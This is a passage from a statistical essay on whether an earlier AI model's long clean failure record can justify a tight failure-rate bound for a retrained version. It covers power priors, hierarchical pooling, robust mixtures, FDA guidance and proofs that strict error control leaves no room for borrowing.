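The very low weight of 0.02 may also be partly due to a flaw in this original method. Ye, Han and colleagues (2022) explain in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* that the method's results depend on how the analyst writes down the old data. For example, with a record of 5 failures in a million sessions and flat priors for the failure rate and a0, the analyst can write the likelihood for the exact sequence of sessions or for the total number of failures. Both contain the same information about the failure rate. But before B has run, the original method makes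 full weight less likely than zero weight by a factor of about 10^34 with the sequence and about a million with the total.

Duan and colleagues corrected this in 2006 with the normalized power prior. For each value of a0, they divide the discounted likelihood times the starting prior by its total area, so that it becomes a proper probability distribution. Any constant in front of the likelihood then cancels, and the old data alone can no longer change the prior for a0. Only the new data can do that:

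posterior for a0 ∝ prior for a0 × probability of the new data given a0

Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023) showed in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that the weight does not approach 1 even when two large data sets agree. Their example uses two trials that compared the antibiotics fidaxomicin and vancomycin for diarrhoea caused by the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*. The estimated risk ratios were 1.17 in the old trial and 1.16 in the new one. As logarithms, these are 0.16 and 0.15, each with a standard error of 0.06. Although the estimates were nearly identical, a flat prior for a0 led to a posterior that was still almost flat.

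More patients would not have helped much. Even if both estimates were identical and the new one had no error, a flat prior on the weight would become a Beta(3/2, 1) distribution, and the average weight would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6. Pawel and colleagues derived this for normally distributed data and showed that it also holds approximately for counts of successes and failures. They suggest the reason is that the analyst has only two studies from which to estimate how much studies differ, however many patients each one includes.

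For A and B, the clean test changes the estimate of a0 even less. With a flat prior, B's 3,000 clean sessions raise the mean of a0 from 0.50 to 0.51. B's 95% upper bound is then about 17 in a million, far below the target of 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of that reassurance comes from the flat prior, which gave a 97% chance that a0 was above the 0.027 threshold before B ran any sessions.

Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) proved in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that the weight, a0, instead tends to zero if the two estimates differ by a fixed amount while both data sets grow. Even a trivial difference has this effect, because with enough data it becomes unmistakable.

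An old record can still count when its weight is near zero. In the bell-shaped case, a0 shrinks at the same rate as the old data set grows, so the old record's effective sample size levels off at a value inversely proportional to the square of the observed difference. This limit is much like the one from a random change, with the observed difference in place of s. As the new data set keeps growing, the old one gradually stops mattering.

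Pawel and colleagues still find the normalized power prior useful because it can discount old data heavily when they conflict with the new data, but the prior for a0 limits how much the analyst can borrow. They suggest fixing a0 from outside knowledge, using a prior concentrated on high weights, or choosing the single weight that best fits the data.

### Setting the weight in practice

An expert's direct estimate of a0 would be hard to interpret, because the right weight changes with the length of the record even when the belief about how versions differ stays the same. With s = 1, the right weight is 0.17 for a record of 5 failures in a million sessions and 0.02 for 50 failures in ten million. An expert who says "0.5" regardless of the length of the record is therefore not expressing a consistent view about the models.

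It is better to ask the expert how much the failure rate could have changed. If the expert is 95% sure that it changed by less than a factor of 3 in either direction, s is about 0.56, and a record of 5 failures in a million sessions gets a weight of 0.39. The weight falls to 0.13 for a factor of 10 and to 0.035 for a factor of 100. Even with a factor of 100, B's 95% upper bound is roughly 1 in 10,000 once its own 3,000 clean sessions are included. A developer with these records could therefore make the claim without believing that B is nearly identical to A.

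That result assumes that the rate is as likely to fall as to rise, and that very large changes are as rare as a bell curve implies. Diehl and Perry's matched groups give some reason to doubt the second assumption. An expert's range also needs checking against real changes, as the engineers' knowledge factor did.

Other methods set the weight by how well the two data sets agree. Shen and colleagues list several, including choosing the a0 that makes the new data most probable and basing a0 on a statistical test of whether the data sets differ. These methods need no expert, and they reduce the weight when the data sets clearly conflict. But they are unstable when failures are rare. With a flat starting prior, the weight that makes B's 3,000 clean sessions most probable is 1, but it would have been 0.003 if one of those sessions had failed.

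Shen and colleagues propose a compromise. The analyst states the largest difference between the old and new results that they would tolerate, then considers two cases, one in which the results are equal and one in which they differ by that amount. The prior for a0 is the Beta distribution that gives the smallest average error across the two cases. This prior is often quite different from a flat one, but it still depends on the analyst's judgement of how large a difference is tolerable.

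A developer can also choose a0 by working out how often the resulting claims would be wrong. *BayesPPDSurv* (Shen, Psioda and Ibrahim, 2024) describes the procedure for clinical trials. The analyst picks a true effect for which the drug should fail, simulates a trial, combines the simulated data with the discounted old data, and checks whether the drug would pass. Over thousands of repetitions, the proportion of passes estimates the type I error rate, which is the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. If that rate is too high, the analyst can lower a0 or require stronger evidence.

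A and B are simple enough that the error rate can be calculated without simulation. With a weight of 0.027, the developer claims a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 whenever B's 3,000 sessions are clean. If B's true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the error rate is therefore 74%, as calculated earlier, compared with the 5% that regulators and statisticians often accept. If the weight is even slightly lower, the developer can't make the claim even after a clean test, so the error rate drops from 74% to zero.

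The 74% applies only if B is bad, so it doesn't measure how likely B is to be bad. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that B fails in 5 of every 10,000 sessions, and that otherwise it almost never fails. After a clean test, the chance that the claim is wrong is 2.4%. If the developer had started at 30% instead of 10%, it would be 8.7%. So the same test and weight can seem reckless or reasonable, depending on how likely one thinks a new version is to be bad.

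### What the FDA accepts

The US Food and Drug Administration has had to decide when a company can rely on its belief about an earlier product. The agency notes in its final but nonbinding *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) that devices usually work by physical means and have local effects in the body. Data on previous generations of a device can therefore sometimes predict the new version's effects "when modifications to the device are minor".

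The guidance defines "minor" by two conditions, without giving a number. Engineers should be satisfied that design and manufacturing differences would not significantly alter the outcome being measured, and clinicians should have no reason to expect the new trial's result to differ in a particular direction. A developer of AI models would find both conditions hard to meet. Retraining can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, and a developer who has spent months trying to make B safer than A will expect the results to differ in that direction.

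FDA also warns that a prior may be "too informative" if it rests on many more patients than the new trial will enrol. It judges this case by case and may recommend discounting the old data. For A and B, there are 333 old sessions for each new one. FDA recommends a minimum amount of data from the new trial, partly to check whether the old information was appropriate. It may accept a higher type I error rate when it is confident in the prior information. Priors based on expert opinion are riskier for the company, because approval could be delayed or jeopardised if FDA's advisers disagree with the experts.

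For drugs and biologics (products such as vaccines), the equivalent is the draft guidance from January 2026, which FDA labels "not for implementation". *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that companies responded by asking FDA to say explicitly that the methods are not only for children's medicines and rare diseases, and to add more examples.

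The draft's example of borrowing from an earlier trial is Rebyota, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infections. The main analysis of its phase 3 trial formally included data from a phase 2 trial of the same product, and FDA approved Rebyota in 2022. This is an easier case than a new generation of a device, because the treatment is meant to stay the same between trials, though the patients and conditions may change.

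The draft is more flexible about error rates than traditional drug regulation. The usual standard allows at most a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. FDA accepts that this standard may not suit a trial that borrows earlier data. It would let a company rely directly on the posterior probability that the drug works, provided that the prior accurately reflects the earlier evidence. The company would have to fix and justify the prior in advance, and calculate how often the trial would reach the right conclusion under a range of plausible beliefs, including pessimistic ones. It would also have to simulate cases in which the old and new data conflict, including one in which the drug has no effect.

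Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the draft more as a list of things a company must justify than as permission to use Bayesian methods. Some of these requirements would transfer easily to AI. For example, a developer could publish its value of s, its reasons for choosing that value and the resulting bounds before testing B. The FDA also suggests that choosing the borrowing method before anyone involved has seen the results of the earlier trials can help. That would be difficult for an AI developer, because it has usually been watching the old model's record for months.

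## Partial pooling across several versions, 1970s to 2020s

A power prior needs a value for s, the typical change from one version to the next, which cannot be estimated from A's record alone. A developer that has released several earlier versions can try to estimate s from how much their failure rates differed. This method is called partial pooling because it treats the versions' rates as different but related, and uses the records to estimate how closely related they are. The insurers' credibility formula and the two-stage nuclear method are early examples. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, traces fully Bayesian forms of the method back to three papers from 1965. He also cites work from the 1960s and 1970s, including a 1975 paper by Bradley Efron and Carl Morris, for the idea of estimating a prior from data instead of relying on judgement.

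### The hierarchical model

The model has three levels. At the lowest, version i has k_i failures in n_i sessions, and each session fails with probability p_i. One level up, the versions' failure rates vary around a common centre:

ln(p_i) = μ + a random deviation with standard deviation τ

The deviations follow a bell curve, and τ is the between-version spread. At the top level of the model, μ and τ have their own priors. Applying Bayes' theorem then gives joint estimates of μ, τ and all the failure rates.

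The records help estimate τ because chance can produce only a limited amount of scatter. If several versions each had 100 failures, chance would move their observed rates by about 10%, so a threefold difference between them would have to be mostly real. With four failures each, chance would move the rates by about 50%, and the same difference could easily be luck.

If τ is zero, the model pools all versions completely. If τ is very large, it estimates each version from that version's own record. For values in between, it pulls each version's estimate towards the common centre, most strongly for versions with few failures.

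### What exchangeability would mean for AI models

The model treats the versions as exchangeable, which means that before seeing the records, the developer has no reason to expect any one version to be better than another or any two to be especially alike. Their failure rates can still differ. The developer can check this assumption by imagining the records with the version names removed. If learning which record belonged to the newest version would change the developer's expectations, the versions are not exchangeable.

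Successive AI models would usually fail this check. The developer tries to make each version safer, while greater capability and new uses may raise the failure rate. Two versions built on the same base model probably resemble each other more than either resembles a version trained from scratch. A later version may also have more recorded failures simply because the developer got better at finding them.

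A developer can partly address this by adding known differences between versions to the statistical model, so that only the unexplained part of each rate has to be exchangeable. But the basic version is still useful for showing how much old records can contribute to an estimate.

### The forecast for the next version

A partial pooling model is useful for a new version because it forecasts the failure rate before any testing. Medical statisticians call this a meta-analytic-predictive prior, because it comes from a meta-analysis (a combined analysis of several studies) and serves as the prior for the next study. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Braga Santos and colleagues, 2026) points out that an analyst can fix this prior before seeing new data, which helps when a regulator has to approve the analysis.

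If τ is known and K earlier versions each have a log rate measured with variance v, the forecast has a variance of

τ² + (τ² + v)/K

The first τ² accounts for the new version's deviation from the centre, and the rest accounts for uncertainty about where the centre is. With one earlier version, the total is 2τ² + v, the same as the formula in *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* for a single earlier trial.

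More versions can reduce only the second part. In *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) derive the limit for infinitely many, infinitely large earlier studies. It has the same form as the limit for a single old record, with τ in place of s. At a failure rate of 5 in a million and τ = 1, the limit is 200,000 sessions. One earlier version can provide at most half of this, and three at most three-quarters.

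Shen and colleagues worked out the discount weight for each old data set when there are several. Suppose τ is 1 and two old versions have the same failure rate, one with 5 failures in a million sessions and the other with 50 in ten million. The first record is worth about 59,000 sessions of the new version and the second about 70,000, so the record that is ten times as long is again worth only 18% more.

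The developer could support the claim that B fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions even with a fairly large spread. If three earlier versions each had 5 failures in a million sessions, the forecast's 95% upper bound would stay below 1 in 10,000 as long as τ was below about 1.6. The developer therefore only has to rule out larger values of τ, but that is hard with three versions.

### Too few versions to estimate the spread

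Gelman illustrated the problem with a study of coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test, in eight schools. He estimated how much the benefit of coaching differed between schools. With a flat prior for this spread and results from all eight schools, the spread was probably below about 20 points, with a small chance of being higher. When he kept only the first three schools, the same prior left a long tail of unreasonably high values. He then used a prior that fell off gradually above about 50 points, which removed most of the tail.

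A flat prior on the spread fails when there are only one or two groups. The estimated spread is then effectively infinite, so no pooling occurs, whatever the records contain. Gelman recommends starting with a flat prior unless there are fewer than about five groups.

Some priors that look neutral make groups seem too similar. One popular choice, the inverse-gamma prior with very small parameters, is sharply peaked near zero. Even the eight-school data could not rule out a spread of zero, so this prior pulled the estimated spread down. A developer who used it as a default would give the old versions' records too much weight.

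Röver and colleagues found similar results in medicine. In a meta-analysis of four trials on exercise and respiratory infections, the data left the estimate of the spread almost unchanged. They warn that with so few studies the prior may largely determine the result.

For example, Williams and colleagues found hateful content in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1 and 17.8 from GPT-5.2. The forecast for the next model treats these three rates as exact, to give the method its best chance. The two priors for τ are half-normal distributions, each the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. The narrow one has a scale of 0.5, a value that Röver and colleagues suggest for log odds ratios, and the wide one has a scale of 2.

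| | Narrow prior (scale 0.5) | Wide prior (scale 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Median τ before the data | 0.34 | 1.35 |
| Median τ after the data | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 95% upper bound for τ after the data | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Worth of the three old records | 8,800 replies | 2,200 replies |
| 95% upper bound for the next model, per 100,000 replies | 67 | 200 |

The data bring the two medians closer, but the upper bounds for the next model still differ by a factor of three. With three exact rates and a half-normal prior, the variance of the forecast is exactly proportional to the prior's scale. Making the prior four times as wide therefore makes the old records worth a quarter as much, and longer records would not change this. A flat prior for τ would give an upper bound of about 1 reply in 10, which is too high to be useful. The next model, GPT-5.4, had a rate of 39.0. This is below all of these bounds, so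 it doesn't show which prior was better.

Treating the observed spread as the true one would be worse. For self-harm content, the first three models' rates had a spread of only about 6%, and GPT-5.4's rate was about six times that spread below their average on the log scale. This change was an improvement, but the same method would have been just as overconfident about a deterioration.

Medical researchers can set the prior for τ from past experience. Röver and colleagues cite an analysis of a large database of medical reviews, which found a typical spread in log odds ratios of 0.28, with 5% of cases above 1.16. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) suggests that values of τ above 2.3, which correspond to roughly tenfold differences between trials, are usually unlikely. None of these figures describes AI models, and retraining might alter a model's behaviour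 more than a change of hospital alters a drug's effect.

A developer could build up comparable experience from other kinds of failure. Gelman describes a model for an experiment with nine sources of variation, which treats the nine spreads as draws from a common distribution and estimates its scale from the data. A developer with four versions and twenty categories of misbehaviour could do the same, and would learn much more about typical spreads than from one category. But a single retraining can shift many categories at once, so the twenty would provide less information than twenty independent categories. The developer would also have to assume that a failure nobody has yet seen varies about as much between versions as failures common enough to measure.

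This is probably the best option for the running example. If all the earlier versions have clean records, their rates are low, but the records don't show whether the rates are equally low or differ a thousandfold. The estimate of τ then has to come from somewhere else.

### Versions in order

The basic model ignores the order of the versions. A random walk model accounts for it by treating each version's log failure rate as the previous version's plus a random change with standard deviation s. As a forecast for the new version, a record from j versions ago then has a variance of v + j × s², so older versions get less weight. Actuaries call this approach evolutionary credibility.

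The older versions add more to the forecast when s is small relative to the noise in the records. If A and its predecessor each had 5 failures, including the predecessor would lower the variance of the forecast by 2% with s = 1 and by 38% with s = 0.2. If the developer knew A's rate exactly, the earlier versions would add nothing to the forecast, although they would still help to estimate s.

The statisticians Mike West and Jeff Harrison popularized a simpler rule for time series, the discount factor. At each step, the forecaster multiplies the effective sample size of the evidence so far by a fixed fraction, such as 0.9. This is convenient when every period brings a similar amount of data, but it would have the same flaw as a fixed discount weight if applied to A's record, because the record's effective sample size would keep growing in proportion to its length.

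The OpenAI data cover only four versions, too few to settle which of the two statistical models fits better for either hateful content or self-harm. In a random walk, versions two steps apart should usually differ more than neighbours, but for hateful content they differed less. The rate changed by factors of 3.3, 2.1 and 2.2 between successive versions, but only by a factor of 1.6 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 and hardly at all from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. This looks more like scatter around a common centre. The self-harm rates fell at every step, which looks more like a trend or a random walk.

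Regression uses measured differences between versions instead of their order. The common centre μ becomes a line, such as μ + β × capability score, and τ measures only the scatter around that line. If capability or a change in training explains much of the variation, the remaining τ is smaller and the old records are more informative about the new model.

But the developer also has to estimate the slope β, usually to predict a version more capable than any before it. With four versions evenly spaced in capability and a fifth one step beyond, the variance of the forecast is 2.5τ², compared with 1.25τ² without the slope. So the regression improves the forecast only if it explains more than half of the variance between versions. Gelman also notes that estimating such slopes without an informative prior can require more than three groups to learn anything useful about the spread.

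The developer can also use measured differences by matching, which means selecting old sessions that resemble those expected for B, for example with the same mix of coding tasks and medical questions, instead of adjusting the failure rates. When Chen and colleagues did this with the two zidovudine trials, they kept only 103 of the 822 old patients. They recommend discounting the matched records as well, because matching corrects only for differences recorded at the start. Matching requests would likewise remove the effect of a change in A's users but not the effect of retraining the model.

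### Allowing for a sudden break

All these statistical models assume that changes follow a bell curve, which makes very large changes extremely rare. An AI model's behaviour may instead stay almost the same through several updates and then change sharply after a new training run. Two methods from medicine allow for this.

Brian Hobbs and colleagues proposed the commensurate prior in 2011. It centres the new rate on the old one and gives the precision of the link, 1/s², its own prior. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* describes how the method can handle success-or-failure data by using log odds, which for rare failures are almost the same as log failure rates. Chen and colleagues use a two-part prior for the precision, with a narrow peak near 200 and a broad region between about 0 and 3. For failure rates, the peak would mean that 95%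 of changes are within about 15%. The broad region would mean that s is at least 0.58, so threefold changes would be fairly common.

Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, add a vague alternative to the forecast from earlier studies:

prior = w × (forecast from the old records) + (1 − w) × (alternative)

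The car industry's knowledge factor has the same form. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, describe w as the prior probability that the old data are consistent with the new, as opposed to completely unrelated. After the new data arrive, Bayes' theorem updates it:

new w = w × P_old / (w × P_old + (1 − w) × P_alt)

P_old is the probability of the new data under the forecast, and P_alt is their probability under the alternative. If the new data conflict with the old records, P_old is small and the old records lose their influence.

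For A and B, suppose the developer starts with w = 0.5. If A's record applies, B's failure rate follows Beta(1, 1,000,001), the result of updating a flat prior on A's million clean sessions. If it doesn't, the developer might use a flat distribution, which Weru and colleagues list as a standard choice for this kind of data. This seems cautious, because the developer then assumes nothing about B.

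For a Beta(1, b) distribution, the probability of n clean sessions is b/(b + n). B's 3,000 clean sessions therefore have a probability of 99.7% if A's record applies and 1 in 3,001 under the flat alternative. This raises the weight on A's record from 50% to 99.97%, and B's 95% upper bound is about 3 in a million, the same as under complete pooling.

The bound is so low because the flat alternative assumes that a bad model fails very often. It gives B an average failure rate of one half and only a 0.1% chance of a rate below 1 in 1,000. In effect, the developer has assumed that B either matches A or fails so often that anyone would notice within minutes. A clean test rules out the second possibility, leaving only the first. The most important danger is a version somewhat worse than A but still good enough to pass the test, and the flat alternative gives this almost no probability.

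With Beta(1, 10,000) as the alternative, B fails about 1 time in 10,000 on average if A's record is irrelevant. B would then have a 77% chance of passing the test, so a pass raises the weight on A's record only to about 56%. The resulting upper bound is about 1.7 in 10,000, which is more than 50 times the bound under the flat alternative and too high for the developer's claim.

| Alternative | Average failure rate under it | Chance of 3,000 clean sessions | Weight on A's record after the test | 95% upper bound for B, per million |
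|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 1 in 2 | 0.03% | 99.97% | 3 |
| Beta(1, 100) | 1 in 100 | 3% | 97% | 4 |
| Beta(1, 1,000) | 1 in 1,000 | 25% | 80% | 350 |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 1 in 10,000 | 77% | 56% | 170 |
| Beta(1, 100,000) | 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 51% | 22 |

The most pessimistic alternatives produce the lowest bounds. The jump between the second and third rows comes partly from the 95% threshold. With Beta(1, 100), a 3% chance remains that A's record is irrelevant, and a 95% bound can exclude any possibility with a probability below 5%. But that 3% chance still accounts for most of the expected failure rate, which is about 11 in a million, higher than the upper bound. A developer who uses a mixture should also report the expected rate.

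The flat alternative also keeps the weight on A's record high when the test goes badly. If one of B's 3,000 sessions had failed, the weight would still be 90%, even though A had no failures in a million. With Beta(1, 10,000) as the alternative, the weight would fall to under 2%.

Statisticians call this effect Lindley's paradox. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, show an extreme case with bell-shaped data, where an almost infinitely wide alternative left all of the weight on the old data however strongly the new data contradicted them. They trace the problem to choosing the prior weight w separately from the width of the alternative. In their example, a weight of 0.5 with an alternative worth one patient's data responds to new data in almost the same way as a weight of 0.11 with an alternative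 worth a sixty-fourth of a patient. An expert's statement of "50% confidence in the old data" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the alternative.

Ratta and colleagues keep a very wide alternative and lower w to match. For B, a flat alternative would need a starting weight of about 0.04% on A's record to end at 56% after the clean test. The upper bound would then be about 7 in 10,000, because a flat alternative does not itself favor low failure rates. To choose w, they would ask experts which new result would leave them evenly split on whether the old data are relevant. This works for a measurement such as blood pressure, but it is too coarse for rare failures, because B's test can only produce whole numbers of failures and most experts would presumably answer "one".

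A developer can instead start with the claim it wants to make and calculate how much starting weight A's record would need. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 after 3,000 clean sessions, the developer needs a starting weight of at least 77% on A's record if the alternative is Beta(1, 10,000). Among alternatives of this shape, the required weight is highest, at 84%, when the alternative's average failure rate is about 1 in 4,000.

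The history of earlier version changes could support a figure like that. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to successful products, a developer with no other knowledge can put the probability that the next version change goes well at 80% after three successful changes in a row and 86% after five, so five would be enough even in the hardest case. But each of those versions needs a record long enough to reveal a moderate increase in the failure rate, and the change from A to B must be the same kind of change as the previous five.

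## What no weighting can guarantee when the change is unknown

The methods described so far all need an assumption about how much the failure rate changed between versions, such as a discount weight, a value for s or a prior probability that A's record applies. When failures are rare, a developer with no basis for such an assumption can't get one from B's own test. The test is far too short to show whether the two records agree, and so whether to count A's record or drop it. Statisticians have also proved that no method can lower B's upper bound and keep it reliable for every possible change.

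### When two clean records agree

Test-then-pool is one of several borrowing methods that Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) examine in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*. The analyst tests whether the old and new records differ, then pools them completely if the test finds no difference and drops the old record if it does.

Suppose A has no failures and B has one. If both versions had the same failure rate, that failure would be equally likely to occur in any of the 1,003,000 sessions, so the chance of it occurring in one of B's 3,000 would be only 0.3%. The developer would conclude that the versions differ and drop A's record. If B also has no failures, the test finds no difference and the developer pools the two records. The result of the check therefore depends only on whether B fails at least once.

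The check would therefore miss a hundredfold increase in the failure rate, from 1 in a million sessions to 1 in 10,000, 74% of the time. It works well only for larger increases, since a model that fails once in 100 sessions would almost certainly fail during the test.

The check would need about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of catching a rate of 1 in 10,000. If that many sessions were clean, they would justify using A's record, but they would also be enough to support the developer's claim without it.

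Methods that adjust the weight gradually have the same problem. For example, with a flat starting prior, the discount weight that makes B's data most probable is already 1 after B's first clean session. The developer would then announce a bound of 3 in a million despite having learned almost nothing about B.

### Why the bound must fail for some versions

A strict 95% upper bound must be at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, whatever that rate is. No bound can meet this standard if it falls below 1 in 1,000 after a clean test because of A's record.

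Let u be the bound the developer announces when B's 3,000 sessions are clean, and suppose u is below 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that B's true rate p lies between u and 1 in 1,000. The chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^3,000, which is more than 5% because p is below 1 in 1,000. Whenever the test is clean, the developer announces u, which is below p, so the bound is wrong more than 5% of the time.

The argument holds whether the developer got u from a fixed weight, a learned weight, a hierarchical model or an expert's guess. To keep the chance of error within 5% for every possible rate, the developer must announce a bound of at least 1 in 1,000 after a clean test, which is the bound from B's sessions alone.

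A's record is also a matter of chance, and a different record would have led to a different bound, but this makes little difference if A is very reliable. If A's true rate were 1 in a billion, a million sessions of A would all be clean 99.9% of the time, so the developer would announce u almost every time B's test was clean.

The size of the problem depends on B's share of the total evidence. If A's record has an effective sample size of m and B has n sessions, the bound is about 3/(m + n). If B's true rate is just above that, the chance of a clean test, and so of a wrong bound, is

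0.05^(n/(m + n))

| Discount weight (a0) | 95% upper bound after a clean test | Chance of a wrong bound if B's rate is just above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 7.5 in 10,000 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 2.3 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.027 | 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 0.29 in 10,000 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.03 in 10,000 | 99% |

Even a developer who drops A's record as soon as B fails once faces these error rates. Keeping a fixed weight is riskier. With a weight of 0.027, the bound stays below 10 in 10,000 until B has failed about 20 times. If B's true rate were 10 in 10,000, the test would produce about three failures, so the bound would almost always be too low.

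### Strict error control leaves no room for borrowing

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved a more general result about whether old data can increase a clinical trial's power, which is the chance of approving a drug that works, without increasing the type I error rate. Many common designs have a uniformly most powerful test, which has the highest power for every possible effect size among all tests with the same limit on type I errors.

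In their proof, the old data are already fixed when the new trial begins, so any rule that combines the two amounts to a list of the new results that would lead to approval. The uniformly most powerful test has at least as much power as any such rule with the same error limit. Old data therefore can't add power, even if the analyst discounts them when they conflict with the new data.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of 40 children, in which a treatment must show a response rate above 20%. Without other data, approval requires 13 responders, and the type I error rate is 4.3%. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded. If the analyst borrows from the adult data, approval requires only 12 responders with a fixed discount weight of 0.5, or 11 with the weight that best fits the data.

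Requiring fewer responders makes approval more likely for good and bad treatments alike. If the true response rate is 40%, the chance of approval rises from 87% when 13 responders are required to 93% with 12 and 96% with 11. If the true rate is 20%, the chance of a wrong approval rises from 4.3% to 8.8% and then 16%. When Kopp-Schneider and colleagues tightened each method's approval threshold to restore the original error limit, every standard method again required 13 responders.

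They also tried an artificial method that used the adult data only when the two response rates matched exactly. Once the error limit was restored, this method led to approval with 12 responders but not with 13.

The same reasoning applies to B. Suppose the developer wants at most a 5% chance of approving B if its true rate is 1 in 10,000. Let q be the chance of approval after a clean test, which can be less than 1 if the decision is partly random. A model with that rate passes cleanly 74% of the time, so 0.74 × q can be at most 5%, which limits q to 6.7%. Even a model that never fails would have at most a 6.7% chance of approval, however long A's record is.

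*Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo, 2023) compares methods fairly by setting the test that doesn't borrow to the same type I error rate as the test that does. For B, a weight of 0.027 means an error rate of 74%. A developer who ignored A but accepted that error rate would announce the same bound of 1 in 10,000, but would have to call it a 26% upper confidence bound.

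A possible compromise is to let the error rate rise to a limit fixed in advance. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) developed this approach for trials that borrow data from an earlier control group. Without a limit, the type I error rate in such a trial can approach 100% if the old and new controls differ enough. For B, a limit of 10% would allow a bound of 7.7 in 10,000, equivalent to counting A's million sessions as about 900 of B's. A limit of 20% would allow a bound of 5.4 in 10,000, still far above the developer's target.

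The theorem assumes that the old data are fixed and that a uniformly most powerful test exists. The second assumption fails in basket trials, which test one drug in several diseases at once, because no single test is best for every pattern of effects across the diseases. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) explains that borrowing between diseases can therefore add power for the patterns that matter most. A developer testing several new models side by side might benefit in the same way, but A's record is already complete.

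### Why the data cannot tighten the bound safely

A developer might accept a bound of 1 in 1,000 in the worst case but still want a lower one when B is like A. Statisticians call an interval adaptive if it becomes shorter when the truth is favourable and stays valid otherwise.

In *On nonparametric confidence intervals*, Low (1997) studied this for the height of an unknown curve at one point. If the curve is smooth, observations further away are informative about that height, much as A's sessions are informative about B if the versions are similar. Low showed that if an interval must also be valid for rougher curves, it cannot shrink faster as data accumulate than it could for those rougher curves, even if the true curve is very smooth.

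Cai and Low (2004), in *An adaptation theory for nonparametric confidence intervals*, explain the difficulty with just two possible values. Suppose they are a distance d apart, and the measurement has a standard error of σ. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x, the average length of a valid 95% interval is at least

d × (0.95 − Φ(d/σ − 1.645))

The two values produce similar data, so an interval that often left one of them out would often be wrong when that one was true. If the values are one standard error apart, the interval must contain both at least 69% of the time, although only one is true. Its average length is therefore at least 69% of the distance between them. At two standard errors, the figure is 31%. For B, the two values are a rate of zero and a rate of 1 in 10,000, which a clean test barely distinguishes.

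Armstrong and Kolesár (2015), in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*, worked out how much an adaptive interval could gain. Their result requires symmetry, meaning that if a curve is possible, so is its mirror image. For model versions, this would mean that B could be better than A by as much as it could be worse. In one standard case, when the curve was perfectly flat, the interval designed for the worst curve was 95.2% as efficient as one designed for flat curves. Tuning the interval to the data could therefore gain less than 5%.

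They conclude that researchers must choose the limit on roughness before looking at the data. The data can show that the chosen limit is too low, but not that it is high enough. Likewise, failures in B's test can show that B is worse than A, but a test with no failures can't rule this out.

An assumption about the direction of the change can remove this obstacle. Cai, Low and Xia (2013) constructed adaptive intervals for curves that only rise or only fall in *Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints*. The natural assumption for a developer is that B is no worse than A. If that is certain, A's upper bound of 3 in a million also applies to B, so B would need no testing. If it is only probable, the developer needs a method such as conservative Bayesian inference, which software reliability researchers designed for such claims.

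### Good estimates without good bounds

A developer who wants only a single best estimate can do better. Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, compared the two tasks. They considered a small randomized trial, which gives an unbiased estimate, and a large set of medical records, which may give a biased one. If the analyst knows the largest possible bias, a simple rule performs nearly as well in the worst case as any rule can. The analyst pools the data if that bias is smaller than the trial's standard error, and otherwise uses the trial alone.

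They then proposed an estimator that can be used when the bias is unknown. It subtracts a margin for chance from the difference between the two estimates, treating any difference within the margin as zero. It then corrects the estimate from the medical records by what remains and combines it with the estimate from the trial.

In simulations with about 250 trial patients and 10,000 medical records, they compared this estimator with one that used the true size of the bias to decide whether to pool. Without bias, the new estimator's mean squared error was two to four times that of the informed estimator, compared with 29 times for the trial alone. With the largest bias, the new estimator's error was two to three times that of the informed estimator, compared with about 21 times for the medical records alone.

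Shrinkage estimators pull noisy estimates towards a more stable value. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein showed a way to shrink three or more estimates together that always lowers their expected total squared error, at least for bell-shaped errors of known size. But this guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate for any one model can get worse.

None of this leads to a better bound. Chen, Zhang and Ye proved that the length of a valid interval has to depend on the largest bias the analyst considers possible, not on the actual bias. Low had already noticed in 1997 that even when an estimate adapts well, the data may not show how accurate it is. Cai and Low showed in *Adaptive estimation of linear functionals under different performance measures* that in many settings, intervals made by putting error bars around an adaptive estimate are either wrong too often or longer than necessary.

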